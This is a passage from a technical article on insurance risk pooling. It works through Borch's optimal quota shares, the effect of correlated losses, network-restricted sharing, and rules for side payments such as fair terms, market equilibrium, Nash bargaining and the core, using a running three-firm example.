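Correlation between the losses changes the variance of the total, and with it the gain from the agreement and the price of joining, but not how the firms should share the losses. Borch's condition contains no probabilities, so firms A, B and C should bear 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the total whether their losses are independent, rise together or offset one another.

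Suppose every pair of firms has the same correlation ρ. Each loss has a variance of 4 and each of the three pairs adds 8ρ, so V = 12 + 24ρ. The firms' stand-alone risk premiums still add to 2.067 million, and the pool's premium is V/20.

| Correlation | Variance of the total | Pool's risk premium | Pooling gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.067 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.600 | 1.467 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 1.200 | 0.867 |
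| 1 | 36 | 1.800 | 0.267 |

The correlation cannot be lower than −0.5, because the variance of the total would then be negative. At −0.5 the losses always add up to 12, so each firm pays a fixed sum and bears no risk.

Taking on slightly more of agent j's loss X_j raises agent i's risk premium at a rate of Cov(Y_i, X_j)/τ_i. Under the quota shares, Y_i is τ_i/T times the total loss S plus a constant, so this rate is Cov(S, X_j)/T for every agent. Moving a small part of any loss from one agent to another therefore cannot lower the total risk premium, so the optimal shares stay the same whatever the covariances are.

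A group can therefore agree on its shares without estimating correlations, which is useful because a group of 100 has 4,950 of them. *On the optimality of linear residual risk sharing* (Yang and Wei, 2025) makes this point for a pool that minimises the sum of its members' variances, which in effect treats them as equally risk-tolerant. Each member pays its own expected loss plus 1/n of the amount by which the total loss exceeds its mean. This fraction is the same for every covariance matrix, so errors in estimating the matrix do not affect it.

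### Diversification and matching

The firms still gain when their losses are perfectly correlated. Since the losses also have the same mean and standard deviation, all three firms lose the same amount X in every outcome, so no firm's loss offsets another's. Under the agreement, A bears 0.6X, B bears 0.9X and C bears 1.5X. A's risk premium falls from 1 million to 0.36 million and B's from 0.67 million to 0.54 million, while C's rises from 0.4 million to 0.9 million. The sum falls by 0.267 million because risk has moved to C, the least risk-averse firm.

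This effect is present at every correlation. Let D = σ_1 + ... + σ_n, which is the standard deviation that the total would have if all the losses were perfectly correlated. Adding and subtracting D²/(2T) splits the pooling gain into two parts:

pooling gain = (D² − V)/(2T) + ½ [Σ σ_i²/τ_i − D²/T].

The diversification part, (D² − V)/(2T), comes from imperfect correlation between the losses. The matching part, in square brackets, comes from shifting risk to more risk-tolerant agents and does not depend on the correlations. For the three firms, D is 6, so diversification contributes 1.2(1 − ρ) million and matching contributes 0.267 million.

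The matching part is never negative. Write each σ_i as the product of σ_i/√τ_i and √τ_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products, then gives

D² ≤ (Σ σ_i²/τ_i) × (Σ τ_i) = T Σ σ_i²/τ_i.

The two sides are equal only if σ_i/√τ_i is proportional to √τ_i, which means σ_i/τ_i is the same for every agent. If the firms' standard deviations were 1.2, 1.8 and 3 instead of 2 each, this ratio would be 0.6 for all of them. Each firm would already carry risk in proportion to its tolerance, and at a correlation of 1 they would gain nothing by pooling.

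Blier-Wong and Lauzier similarly distinguish two ways a new member can help a pool. A member whose loss is imperfectly correlated with the others brings diversification, while a reinsurer with no loss of its own brings only "risk-bearing capacity". Adding capacity reduces the value of diversification, because a more tolerant group would have minded the undiversified risk less. If an investor with a tolerance of 10 and no loss joins the three firms when their losses are independent, the matching part rises from 0.267 million to 1.167 million, but the diversification part falls from 1.2 million to 0.6 million.

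Pooling can reduce risk substantially even when losses are far from independent. *Sharing the risk* (2026), a discussion paper by staff of the European Stability Mechanism and the European insurance regulator EIOPA, uses catastrophe models to estimate the effect of pooling natural disasters across 21 countries. It measures risk by the loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. Pooling the different perils within each country lowers the sum of these losses by 22%, and pooling the countries as well brings the reduction to 67%. For the three firms, the comparable reduction is in the standard deviation of their total loss relative to D, which is 42% if their losses are independent and 18% if the correlation is 0.5. The European reduction is larger because a flood in Germany is largely unrelated to an earthquake in Greece, although one flood on the Danube can hit several countries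 at once.

### Large pools

A larger pool cannot diversify away a risk that all its members share. Take n identical agents, each with tolerance τ and a loss of variance σ², and let every pair of losses have correlation ρ. Then T = nτ and V = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Dividing the pool's risk premium, V/(2T), by n gives the cost per head above the mean:

ρσ²/(2τ) + (1 − ρ)σ²/(2nτ).

As n grows, the second term goes to zero and the cost per head tends to ρσ²/(2τ), which is zero only if ρ is zero. A fixed negative correlation is impossible in a large pool because ρ cannot be below −1/(n − 1). The table gives the cost per head for agents like firm A, with a variance of 4 and a tolerance of 2.

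| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to detect in a short run of data, makes the premium in a pool of 100 agents about eleven times as high as with independent losses. One can think of each loss as the sum of a common shock, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a shock specific to the agent. Pooling averages out the agent-specific shocks but leaves the common one.

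A large pool therefore gains more from outside investors than from more members of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the pool from 100 members to 200 lowers the premium per member from 0.109 to 0.105. Adding investors who have no losses and the same combined risk tolerance as the original 100 members would instead halve the pool's premium, to 0.055 per original member.

When the variances are equal but correlations differ between pairs, the limit depends on the average correlation. This average may be 0.5 for a pool of farms in one valley and close to zero for a pool spread over a continent, even if neighbouring farms are equally correlated in both.

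### Risks outside the agreement

So far the agreement has covered every risk the agents face. In practice, a firm may also face risks it cannot bring into the pool, such as uncertain sales or lawsuits. With exponential utility, these risks change the agents' shares of the pooled losses if they are correlated with those losses, but not otherwise.

Let R_i be agent i's outside risk, measured as a cost, and suppose that the outside risks and the losses are jointly Gaussian. Regress R_i on the total loss:

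R_i = constant + β_i S + e_i, where β_i = Cov(R_i, S)/V.

Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainder e_i is independent of S. If the agreement depends only on S, the remainder adds a fixed amount to the agent's certainty-equivalent cost, and no division can change it. What the agents can share is the exposure Y_i + β_i S. These exposures add up to (1 + Σ β_j)S, and the usual argument says that each agent should bear a fraction τ_i/T of that sum, plus a constant. Agent i's payment therefore has the slope

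(τ_i/T)(1 + Σ β_j) − β_i.

The slopes still add up to one. The next table shows what happens when only firm A has an outside risk correlated with the total.

| A's coefficient, β_A | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

A negative coefficient describes a firm such as a builder, which gets more work after a storm and can take a larger share of the storm damage. At a coefficient of 0.25, A should bear no part of the pooled loss, because its outside business already exposes it to a quarter of the total. If the three losses are independent, an outside risk with a standard deviation of 2 and a moderate correlation of 0.43 with the total is enough to produce this coefficient. If the firms ignored this outside risk and kept A's share at 20%, their combined risk premium would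 be 0.15 million higher than necessary.

The shares stay the same if the coefficients are proportional to the agents' risk tolerances. For example, a recession that hurts every firm in proportion to its risk tolerance raises everyone's costs but gives the firms no reason to change their agreement.

Outside risks can also undermine the principle that payments should depend only on the total. Suppose that A supplies B and loses orders whenever B has a fire. A should then take a smaller share of B's loss than of C's. If the agreement can treat each loss separately, agent i's share of loss j is

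(τ_i/T)(1 + Σ_k β_kj) − β_ij,

where β_ij is the coefficient on X_j when agent i's outside risk is regressed on all the losses together.

Restrictions on what one agent can trade can also harm others. In *The Limits to Local Insurance*, Gierlinger and Milán (2021) study economies in which agents may be able to trade only some of the risks. They find that insurance is incomplete unless at least one agent can trade every risk, and that an agent's protection against several bad events at once depends on what the other agents can trade.

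### When only some agents can share

A restriction on who can share with whom has a similar effect. *Informal Risk Sharing with Local Information* (Ambrus, Gao and Milán, 2016) considers people linked in a network, such as friends in a village. Only linked people can make transfers to each other, and a transfer can depend only on incomes that both observe. Borch's condition then holds on average instead of in every outcome. The ratio of two linked people's expected marginal utilities, given what they both know, must be constant.

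Ambrus and colleagues solve the model for exponential utility, equal tolerances and jointly Gaussian incomes of equal variance σ². If we treat a shortfall in income as a loss, and losses are independent, their solution has each person split their own loss equally among themselves and their neighbours in the network. For example, if three people stand in a line and the two at the ends are not linked, the middle person keeps a third of their own loss and takes half of each neighbour's. The three people's variances then add up to 1.33σ², compared with σ² if all three could share everything and 3σ² if nobody shared.

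The middle person bears a variance of 0.61σ² and the two people at the ends bear 0.36σ² each, so the middle person acts as an insurer and needs payment for it. With equal Pareto weights, each of the other two pays the middle person σ²/(24τ), which leaves all three equally well off.

A person with d neighbours splits a loss into d + 1 equal parts, which contributes σ²/(d + 1) to the total variance. Each extra link reduces this contribution by less than the one before, so a given number of links reduces the total variance most when they are spread evenly. Four people with three links have a total variance of 1.67σ² in a line and 1.75σ² in a star, where one person is linked to the other three. *Collaborative Insurance Sustainability and Network Structure* (Charpentier, Kouakou and colleagues, 2022), which also studies independent losses, treats the number of links per member as the crucial feature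 of a network.

Correlation changes these shares. If every pair of losses in the line of three has a correlation of 0.5, the middle person should pass 38% of their own loss to each neighbour instead of 33%, and take 43% of each neighbour's loss instead of 50%, because they hold parts of three losses and would otherwise be too exposed to the common shock. The arrangement still achieves 81% of the reduction in variance that full sharing would bring, compared with 83% when the losses are independent.

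Local sharing works much less well when the people who are linked have the most strongly correlated losses. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, each linked to the two beside them, and the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between people two places apart, and so on. If everyone could share with everyone, each person's variance would fall by 98%, since most pairs are far apart and almost uncorrelated. If they could share only with their neighbours, the best arrangement would lower it by less than 10%. Ambrus and colleagues prove that in a very large ring the benefit of local sharing disappears as the correlation between neighbours approaches 1.

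They suggest that this could explain why Kazianga and Udry found that informal insurance did little in the setting they studied, although many other studies found that it worked well. People who are socially close often do similar work, so the same drought hits them all.

This model and models of limited enforcement make opposite predictions about people with many links. If people cannot promise large transfers, those with many links should have the steadiest consumption, because they have more people to turn to. If the obstacle is information, they should have the most variable consumption, because they insure others. Ambrus and colleagues simulated incomes on two real village networks in India. The correlation between a household's number of links and the variance of its consumption was about 0.2 in their own model and ranged from −0.28 to −0.89 in the enforcement model. Because the incomes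 were simulated, these figures show only what the two theories predict. Milán separately found that the predicted transfers were good predictors of actual food exchanges between households in the Bolivian Amazon.

### Removing one link between four agents

*Optimal Risk-Sharing Rules in Network-Based Decentralized Insurance* (Fogarty, Loke and colleagues, 2026) studies networks under stricter rules. Agents can take fractions of one another's losses but cannot add constant payments, and each agent's expected payment must equal its expected loss. The group chooses the fractions that minimise the sum of the agents' variances.

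In Fogarty and colleagues' main example, four agents each have a loss with a mean and variance of 1. When all of them can share and the losses are independent, each takes a quarter of every loss and the minimum is 0.5. Removing the link between agents 2 and 4 raises it to 0.6. The paper then sets the correlation between the four pairs around the outside (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 1) to 1/3, which raises the minimum to 0.905, or to −1/3, which lowers it to 0.275. A comparison with full sharing shows that most of this change is not due to the missing link.

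| Losses | All agents linked | One link missing | Share of own loss agent 2 keeps, link missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation −1/3 | 0.167 | 0.275 | 43% |
| Independent | 0.500 | 0.600 | 40% |
| Correlation 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.905 | 29% |

The missing link reduces the gain from risk sharing by 0.11, 0.10 and 0.07 in the three cases. The reduction is largest when the losses offset one another, because the agents then gain the most from combining all four losses.

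The shares in the last column change because agent 2 can hold only the losses of agents 1, 2 and 3. When agent 2's loss is positively correlated with those of agents 1 and 3, which are uncorrelated with each other, agent 2 does better to pass on more of its own loss and take on more of theirs.

Part of the increase from 0.5 to 0.6 comes from the ban on constant payments. Splitting each loss equally among an agent and its neighbours would give 0.583. But agents 1 and 3, who have the most links, would then expect to pay 1.17 each against an expected loss of 1, and the ban would stop the others from compensating them with a fixed sum.

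### When side payments are ruled out or restricted

If constant payments are banned, correlation can matter even when everyone is linked. Feng, Liu and Taylor derived the best rule for that case in *Peer-to-peer risk sharing with an application to flood risk pooling*. Such a rule has the advantage that nobody pays anything if nobody has a loss.

Let μ_i be agent i's expected loss and μ̄ the average expected loss. With constants allowed, equally tolerant agents would each pay S/n plus a side payment of μ_i − μ̄, which makes the expected payment equal to the expected loss. The Feng–Liu–Taylor rule replaces the constant with a random payment that has the same mean:

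Y_i = S/n + (μ_i − μ̄)M.

Here M is the weighted sum of the losses that has a mean of 1 and the smallest possible variance. If C is the covariance matrix of the losses and μ the vector of their means, the weights are the entries of C⁻¹μ divided by μᵀC⁻¹μ. Each agent's share of each loss now depends on the correlations, which enter through C.

Yang and Wei prove that the Feng–Liu–Taylor rule leaves a higher total variance than the rule with constants unless all the expected losses are equal. The excess is the variance of M multiplied by the sum of the squares (μ_i − μ̄)². They also show that the total variance is at least as sensitive to an increase in the covariance matrix under the Feng–Liu–Taylor rule as under the rule with constants.

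Fogarty and colleagues give an example in which the expected losses are 0.25, 1 and 4 and the losses are independent, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is 3 without sharing, 1 with side payments and 1.46 under the Feng–Liu–Taylor rule. Under that rule, the agent with the largest expected loss keeps 86% of its own loss. The agent with the smallest expected loss takes a −1.8% share of the largest agent's loss, so it receives money when that agent has a bad year. Other rules without fixed transfers avoid the negative share and still keep the smallest agent's expected payment at 0.25, but their total variance is higher. For example, barring these two agents from sharing with each other raises the minimum total variance to 1.68.

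The same reasoning applies to unequal tolerances if the group minimises its combined risk premium. The rule becomes Y_i = (τ_i/T)S + k_i M, where k_i is the side payment that would have made agent i's expected payment equal its expected loss. These side payments are 1.6, 0.4 and −2 for firms A, B and C. If every pair of losses has the same correlation, M is S/12 and each firm pays a third of the total, regardless of its tolerance. With independent losses, the combined risk premium is then 0.689 million, compared with 0.6 million when the firms share the total in proportion to their tolerances.

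If only A's and B's losses are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.5, the shares depend on whose loss it is. A pays 31% of its own and B's losses, but 37% of C's. C pays 36% of A's and B's losses and 29% of its own.

Correlation can also change the shares when the group allows side payments but requires each agent's expected payment to equal that agent's expected loss. Nobody can then be paid for taking on more risk, so an agent with a fairly safe loss may end up worse off. Yang and Wei prevent this by requiring that no agent's variance increases.

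| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviation of the total | Shares of the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | 26.7%, 36.6%, 36.6% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| 1 | 6 | 16.7%, 33.3%, 50% |

Yang and Wei compare the solution to pouring water into connected tanks of different heights. The amount of water is the standard deviation of the total loss, and the height of each tank is the standard deviation of that agent's own loss. The water rises equally in every tank until the lowest one is full, and the rest goes into the others. Higher correlation increases the standard deviation of the total, so the agents with the safest losses reach their limits and the agent with the riskiest loss has to keep a larger share.

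## Choosing the side payments

Borch's theorem sets the firms' quota shares at 20, 30 and 50 per cent but does not determine the side payments. As Wyler notes, many Pareto-optimal divisions leave some member worse off than it would be alone, and that member can refuse to sign. If the losses are independent, firm A's cost is 5 million alone and 2.52 million plus its side payment in the pool, so A will pay at most 2.48 million. B will pay at most 0.89 million, and C must receive at least 1.9 million. Within these limits, the firms can divide the pooling gain of 1.467 million in any way, and because the frontier is flat, every division is equally efficient.

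Customary formulas do not determine which side payments to choose. In *Cooperative Game Theory and Its Insurance Applications*, Lemaire considers two groups of people who each set up a small insurance company. The companies need total premiums of 19 and 32 separately, but only 45 if they merge. Actuaries would traditionally divide the 45 in proportion to expected claims, so the groups would pay 15 and 30. The group with the safer risks then keeps 4 of the 6 units saved, and Lemaire calls the rule "completely arbitrary".

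### Actuarially fair terms

Buhlmann and Jewell start from a principle that many insurers would accept: over the long run, no member of a pool should profit at another's expense. In its simplest form, this means that each agent's expected payment equals its expected loss,

(τ_i/T) E[S] + k_i = μ_i.

The side payment is therefore k_i = μ_i − (τ_i/T) E[S]. As before, A pays 1.6 million, B pays 0.4 million and C receives 2 million. The agreement changes only the risk premium, and agent i gains

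σ_i²/(2τ_i) − τ_i V/(2T²) = (τ_i/2) [(σ_i/τ_i)² − V/T²].

A gains 0.88 million, B 0.487 million and C 0.10 million.

An agent gains on fair terms only if the ratio of its standard deviation to its risk tolerance exceeds the pool's ratio. C narrowly meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.4 against 0.346. If every pair of losses has correlation ρ, then V = 12 + 24ρ and C's gain is 0.1 − 0.6ρ, so C loses once ρ exceeds 1/6. At ρ = 0.5, the three firms together would gain 0.867 million, with A gaining 0.76 million and B 0.31 million, but C would lose 0.2 million and so would stay out.

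Greater tolerance has the same effect. With independent losses, C would refuse fair terms if its tolerance were above about 6.8. An investor with no loss of its own would always refuse them, because it would take on risk for a payment that only covers the expected claims.

Buhlmann and Jewell concluded that "fair pools will not always form", because a company can lose by joining one. The company that loses is typically a large, risk-tolerant one with a small, risk-averse partner, since the larger company has to carry most of the bad outcomes. The partner can offer to pay it extra to stay in the pool, but the terms are then no longer fair.

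Fair terms have the advantage of requiring only the expected losses once the shares are known. In one of Buhlmann and Jewell's examples, the most risk-tolerant of five companies brings 30% of the expected claims, takes 58.5% of the total and receives a side payment equal to 28.5% of the expected total. The total claims have a Pareto distribution, so with exponential utility every division leaves at least one company with an infinite cost. The companies can still calculate fair side payments, but they cannot tell from them whether anyone benefits.

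For utility functions where the agents' shares depend on the side payments, Niakh gives a fast algorithm that can find fair terms for more than a thousand agents with bounded losses. With exponential utility, finding fair terms takes only one subtraction per agent.

### The price of a loss

On fair terms, C carries half of the group's risk and earns nothing for it, whereas in a market it would charge. Bühlmann (1980), in *An Economic Premium Principle*, models a market in which agents trade payments that depend on the outcome, at prices they take as given. Let φ be the price of one unit of money in a given outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome. A random payment Y then has the price E[φY]. A sure payment of 1 costs 1, so E[φ] = 1.

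Each agent can exchange its loss X_i for any payment Y_i with the same price. It does best to shift its payments between outcomes until its marginal utility is proportional to φ:

exp(Y_i/τ_i) = C_i φ,

where C_i is a constant. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ_i gives Y_i = τ_i ln φ + τ_i ln C_i. The payments must add up to S, so

S = T ln φ + constant,

and therefore

φ = exp(S/T) / E[exp(S/T)].

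Money costs more in outcomes where the total loss is large. With T = 10, a unit of money paid if the total loss is 18 million costs 1.82 times as much as a unit paid in an equally likely outcome where the total is 12 million.

The condition on marginal utility is Borch's condition, with φ proportional to the common value J, so the market reaches a Pareto-optimal division with the usual quota shares. In 1962 Borch showed that one can define a price for uncertainty that makes supply equal demand, but he concluded that companies taking this price as given would not in general reach a Pareto optimum and would have to negotiate. Buhlmann's agents avoid this problem because money has a separate price in every outcome, which lets them buy any division they can afford.

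Aase points out that in general each Pareto-optimal division has its own set of prices. But with exponential utility, φ contains only S and T, so the prices are the same whatever side payments the agents choose.

For jointly Gaussian losses, the price has a simple form. Regress agent i's loss on the total:

X_i = μ_i + b_i (S − E[S]) + e_i, where b_i = Cov(X_i, S)/V.

The remainder e_i has a mean of zero and is independent of S, so weighting the outcomes by φ leaves its mean at zero. The same weighting raises the mean of S by V/T, just as the factor exp(y/τ) moved the centre of a single Gaussian loss by σ²/τ. Hence

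price of X_i = μ_i + Cov(X_i, S)/T.

Each firm's loss has a covariance of 4 with the total, so each loss has a price of 4.4 million. The three prices add up to 13.2 million, while the pool's cost is 12.6 million. The prices exceed the cost because the market prices every unit of risk at the cost of bearing the last one. The total risk premium rises with the square of the amount of risk borne, so the last unit costs twice the average, and those who bear the risk keep the difference.

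The general formula, E[φX], also applies to losses that are not Gaussian. If a loss is independent of the others, its price depends only on its own distribution and on T. Buhlmann calls this pricing rule the Esscher principle. Aase applies it to a policyholder and an insurer who share an exponentially distributed loss. If the mean loss is 2 million, the policyholder's tolerance is 2 million and the insurer's is 8 million, the insurer covers 80% of the loss and charges 2 million, against an expected payout of 1.6 million. The insurer would refuse a premium of 1.6 million because bearing its share of the loss is as bad for it as losing 1.79 million for certain.

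### Equilibrium terms

Each agent can afford its quota share only if the price of its payment equals the price of its loss. The total loss has a price of E[S] + V/T, so the side payment is

k_i = μ_i + Cov(X_i, S)/T − (τ_i/T)(E[S] + V/T).

A pays 1.76 million, B pays 0.44 million and C receives 2.2 million, 10% more each than on fair terms. Subtracting each agent's cost in the pool from its stand-alone cost gives a gain of

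σ_i²/(2τ_i) − Cov(X_i, S)/T + τ_i V/(2T²) = (τ_i/2) Var(X_i/τ_i − S/T).

The individual gains that Blier-Wong and Lauzier derived come to 0.72 million for A, 0.447 million for B and 0.30 million for C.

A variance cannot be negative, so no agent is worse off on equilibrium terms. The economic reason, as Aase notes, is that every agent can afford to keep its own loss and trades only if it prefers something else. If every pair of losses has correlation ρ, C gains 0.3 − 0.2ρ, which is positive even when the losses are perfectly correlated.

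Equilibrium terms can also be seen as one version of fair terms. Buhlmann and Jewell allowed the members to compare what they bring with what they pay by any common premium formula that weights some outcomes more than others. If the weights are φ, their fairness condition yields the equilibrium side payments. The disagreement is then about whether a fair comparison should value the same payment more in a bad year than in a good one.

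Some combinations of utility functions and losses have no market equilibrium. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate* (Aase, 2008) gives an example with logarithmic utility in which total wealth is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The market then has no equilibrium prices with finite variance. With exponential utility and jointly Gaussian losses, the side payments are always finite, even though the losses have no upper limit.

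### Losses that offset the others

A loss that tends to be small when the total S is large has a negative covariance with S, so its price is below its mean. Suppose A's and B's losses have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and each have a correlation of −0.8 with C's. The covariance of C's loss with the total is then 4 − 3.2 − 3.2 = −2.4, so its price is 3.76 million. Another firm would take over a small part of C's loss for less than the expected claims, because those claims would mostly arrive when the firm had little else to pay.

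C does better on equilibrium terms because its loss tends to offset the others' losses. Its expected payment is then 3.6 million, compared with an expected loss of 4 million, and it gains 0.72 million. On fair terms it would gain only 0.32 million, because fair side payments don't reflect this offset.

The price formula closely resembles the capital asset pricing model, the standard theory of share prices in finance. In that model, investors demand a higher expected return from a share that rises and falls with the market. For losses, the equivalent relation is

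price of X_i − μ_i = [Cov(X_i, S)/V] × (price of S − E[S]).

The ratio in square brackets is the loss's "beta". It is 1/3 for each firm when the losses are independent, so each loss carries a third of the total loading of 1.2 million. The variance of a loss affects its loading only by contributing to this covariance. C's loss is cheap to pass on for the same reason that shares with a negative beta are priced to give a low expected return.

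Borch obtained the capital asset pricing model as a special case of his insurance market by assuming quadratic utility. Muller, in *Economic Premium Principles in Insurance and the Capital Asset Pricing Model*, started from the asset pricing model and treated an insurer as an intermediary between its policyholders and the capital market. The premiums he derived agree with Buhlmann's principle.

Aase was reluctant to rely on the Gaussian version in insurance, where claims are never negative and are usually skewed. The error is small for the three firms. If their losses were independent gamma variables with the same mean and variance, the true price of each would be 4.44 million, compared with 4.40 million from the covariance formula. The approximation works better here than it did for A's stand-alone cost because the price depends on the group's tolerance of 10 rather than A's tolerance of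 2.

Borch listed four things on which an insurance premium should depend: the distribution of the loss, its relation to the other losses in the market, the market's attitude to risk, and the insurers' total assets. Under exponential utility, the premium does not depend on total assets. This is a limitation, since Aase observes that premiums tend to fall when insurers have more capital. An analyst using the exponential model would have to represent extra capital as a higher T.

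### Nash bargaining

Price-taking is hard to defend when there are only two or three companies, each large enough to affect the terms. Borch proposed in 1960 that two companies choose the treaty that maximises the product of their gains in expected utility. The rule comes from John Nash, whose basic assumption was that two rational bargainers in identical positions would maximise their joint gain and split it equally. Changing the units of either company's utility multiplies the product by a constant, so it does not affect which treaty is chosen.

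The same product can be used for any number of agents. Let c_i be agent i's stand-alone cost and g_i its gain in money. Leaving out a constant factor that depends on wealth, the agent's expected utility rises from −exp(c_i/τ_i) to −exp((c_i − g_i)/τ_i). The increase is exp(c_i/τ_i) times 1 − exp(−g_i/τ_i), and only the second factor depends on the bargain. The agents therefore maximise

Π [1 − exp(−g_i/τ_i)],

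subject to the gains adding up to the pooling gain. At the maximum, moving a small sum from one agent to another leaves the logarithm of the product unchanged, so the derivative

1 / (τ_i [exp(g_i/τ_i) − 1])

is the same for every agent. Call this common value 1/x. Rearranging gives

g_i = τ_i ln(1 + x/τ_i),

with x set so that the gains add up. For the three firms, x is about 0.532, and the gains are 0.472 million for A, 0.490 million for B and 0.505 million for C. A pays 2.01 million, B pays 0.40 million and C receives 2.41 million.

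Firm A, the most risk-averse, gains least. Its marginal utility of money falls faster than C's, so it gains less utility from bargaining for a larger share. The firms split the gain almost equally here because the sums at stake are small relative to their risk tolerances. If every firm's standard deviation were 6 instead of 2, the pooling gain would be 13.2 million, and A, B and C would receive 3.5, 4.3 and 5.4 million.

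Borch found the same pattern in an example where a risk-averse company hands its whole portfolio to a risk-neutral one. The riskier the portfolio, the more the first company wants to be rid of it, and the more the second can charge. If firm A bargained in this way with a risk-neutral reinsurer, it would pay 4.53 million to pass on its loss. If the variance doubled and the expected loss stayed at 4 million, it would pay 5.11 million.

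In a competitive market, A would pay only 4 million in either case, because a risk-neutral participant makes T infinite and the loading disappears. The difference comes entirely from the reinsurer's bargaining power. Borch's model excludes any third company from the negotiations, but he recognised that a competing offer would force the reinsurer to improve its terms unless the two reinsurers colluded.

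Nash bargaining also fails when an agent's position without an agreement is infinitely bad. Borch met this problem with a company that had logarithmic utility and some chance of ruin. He expected its partner to take over the portfolio and all the company's funds. The policyholder in the insurance example above has the same problem because its stand-alone cost is infinite. Any agreement that makes its cost finite gives it an infinite gain in utility, so the product of the agents' gains cannot rank those agreements. This does not affect the market price of 2 million.

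Gerber and Pafumi proposed another solution, based on the synergy potential, which for exponential utility equals the pooling gain. Suppose someone withdrew that sum from the pool, and side payments left every firm exactly as well off as it was alone. Those side payments would fix the Pareto weights. If the firms then put the money back without changing the weights, it would reduce the total they had to pay, and each firm would receive its quota share of it: 0.29 million for A, 0.44 million for B and 0.73 million for C. This division would favour the tolerant firm even more than Nash bargaining does.

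### Which firms each rule favours

The table compares the side payments and gains, in millions, when the losses are independent. A negative side payment is money received.

| | Fair terms | Equilibrium terms | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's side payment | 1.60 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| B's side payment | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C's side payment | −2.00 | −2.20 | −2.41 |
| A's gain | 0.880 | 0.720 | 0.472 |
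| B's gain | 0.487 | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| C's gain | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.505 |

The rules differ much more when one firm brings most of the risk. If A's standard deviation is 6 and the other two firms' stay at 2, the pooling gain rises to 7.87 million, and the firms divide it as follows.

| | Fair terms | Equilibrium terms | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 8.56 | 5.84 | 2.24 |
| B's gain | 0.01 | 0.93 | 2.60 |
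| C's gain | −0.70 | 1.10 | 3.02 |

On fair terms, A passes most of its risk to the others without paying them for it, and C would refuse. On equilibrium terms, A pays the market price for the risk, which is 7.6 million for a loss with a mean of 4 million, and still gains most because it had the most to lose. Under Nash bargaining, B and C take more than two-thirds of the gain, which they can do only if A has no alternative and each of them can block the whole agreement. If A could make a separate deal with C, B's claim to 2.60 million would be weaker, but the Nash product of gains does not account for such deals. Lemaire therefore turned to the Shapley value, which accounts for what smaller groups could achieve.

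The rules also differ in how much the agents need to know. All the rules require the agents' risk tolerances, because the quota shares depend on them. Fair terms otherwise require only the expected losses, which are usually the easiest figures to estimate from past claims. Equilibrium terms also require each loss's covariance with the total. The agents could estimate these covariances from a record of their individual and total losses, without needing a correlation for every pair.

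Nash bargaining depends on each agent's stand-alone cost, which is what it would face without an agreement. Each agent knows its own stand-alone cost best and has a reason to misrepresent it. *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019) models an insurer and a reinsurer who each choose which risk preferences to present in the negotiations. In equilibrium, one of them mimics the other's preferences.

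## Breakaway groups, new members and false reports

Side payments can keep each firm from leaving the pool alone, but two firms might still do better by leaving together. Cooperative game theory deals with this problem by asking what every subgroup could achieve on its own. With exponential utility and jointly Gaussian losses, the answer is a sum of money. If G is a subgroup with combined tolerance T_G and combined loss X_G, its members could form their own pool at a total cost of

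E[X_G] + Var(X_G)/(2T_G),

and could split that cost in any way through side payments.

### The core

Terms are in the core if no subgroup pays more in the pool than it would on its own. A subgroup can be a single agent, so core terms leave no agent worse off than it would be alone.

With three firms, the core is the set of divisions in which no firm gains more than it adds to the pooling gain. When the losses are independent, B and C alone would gain 0.567 million and all three firms gain 1.467 million, so A can gain at most 0.9 million. The limits for B and C are 0.638 million and 0.6 million. Fair terms, equilibrium terms and Nash bargaining all give gains within these limits.

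The rules give different results when A's standard deviation is 6. The next table adds two solutions from game theory. The Shapley value pays each firm the average of what it adds over every order in which the firms could join. The nucleolus makes the least satisfied subgroup as well off as possible, then the next least satisfied, and so on.

| | Most the core allows | Equilibrium terms | Nash bargaining | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
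|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 7.30 | 5.84 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 6.10 |
| B's gain | 1.32 | 0.93 | 2.60 | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| C's gain | 2.20 | 1.10 | 3.02 | 1.92 | 1.10 |

Nash bargaining gives B about twice what B contributes, so A and C would do better without B. Even the Shapley value gives B slightly too much, because it includes the orders in which B joins A before C does, and B contributes more in those orders. Blier-Wong and Lauzier find the same failure in an example where two of three members almost perfectly hedge each other. The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is not empty.

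### Why equilibrium terms are stable

On equilibrium terms, agent i's cost is μ_i + Cov(X_i, S)/T − τ_i V/(2T²). Adding up over the members of G gives

E[X_G] + Cov(X_G, S)/T − T_G V/(2T²).

Subtracting this from the subgroup's cost on its own leaves its advantage from staying:

Var(X_G)/(2T_G) − Cov(X_G, S)/T + T_G V/(2T²) = (T_G/2) Var(X_G/T_G − S/T).

This is the formula for a single agent's gain on equilibrium terms, with the subgroup treated as one agent. The gain is never negative, so no subgroup can benefit by leaving, however the losses are correlated.

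The result also has an economic explanation that does not require Gaussian losses. In a market, each agent exchanges its loss for the best payment it can afford. If leaving made every member of G better off, each member's new payment would be one it could not afford in the market, so it would have a lower price than the member's loss. The total price of G's new payments would then be lower than that of its losses. This is impossible because the new payments must add up to the same losses.

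### When fair terms fail

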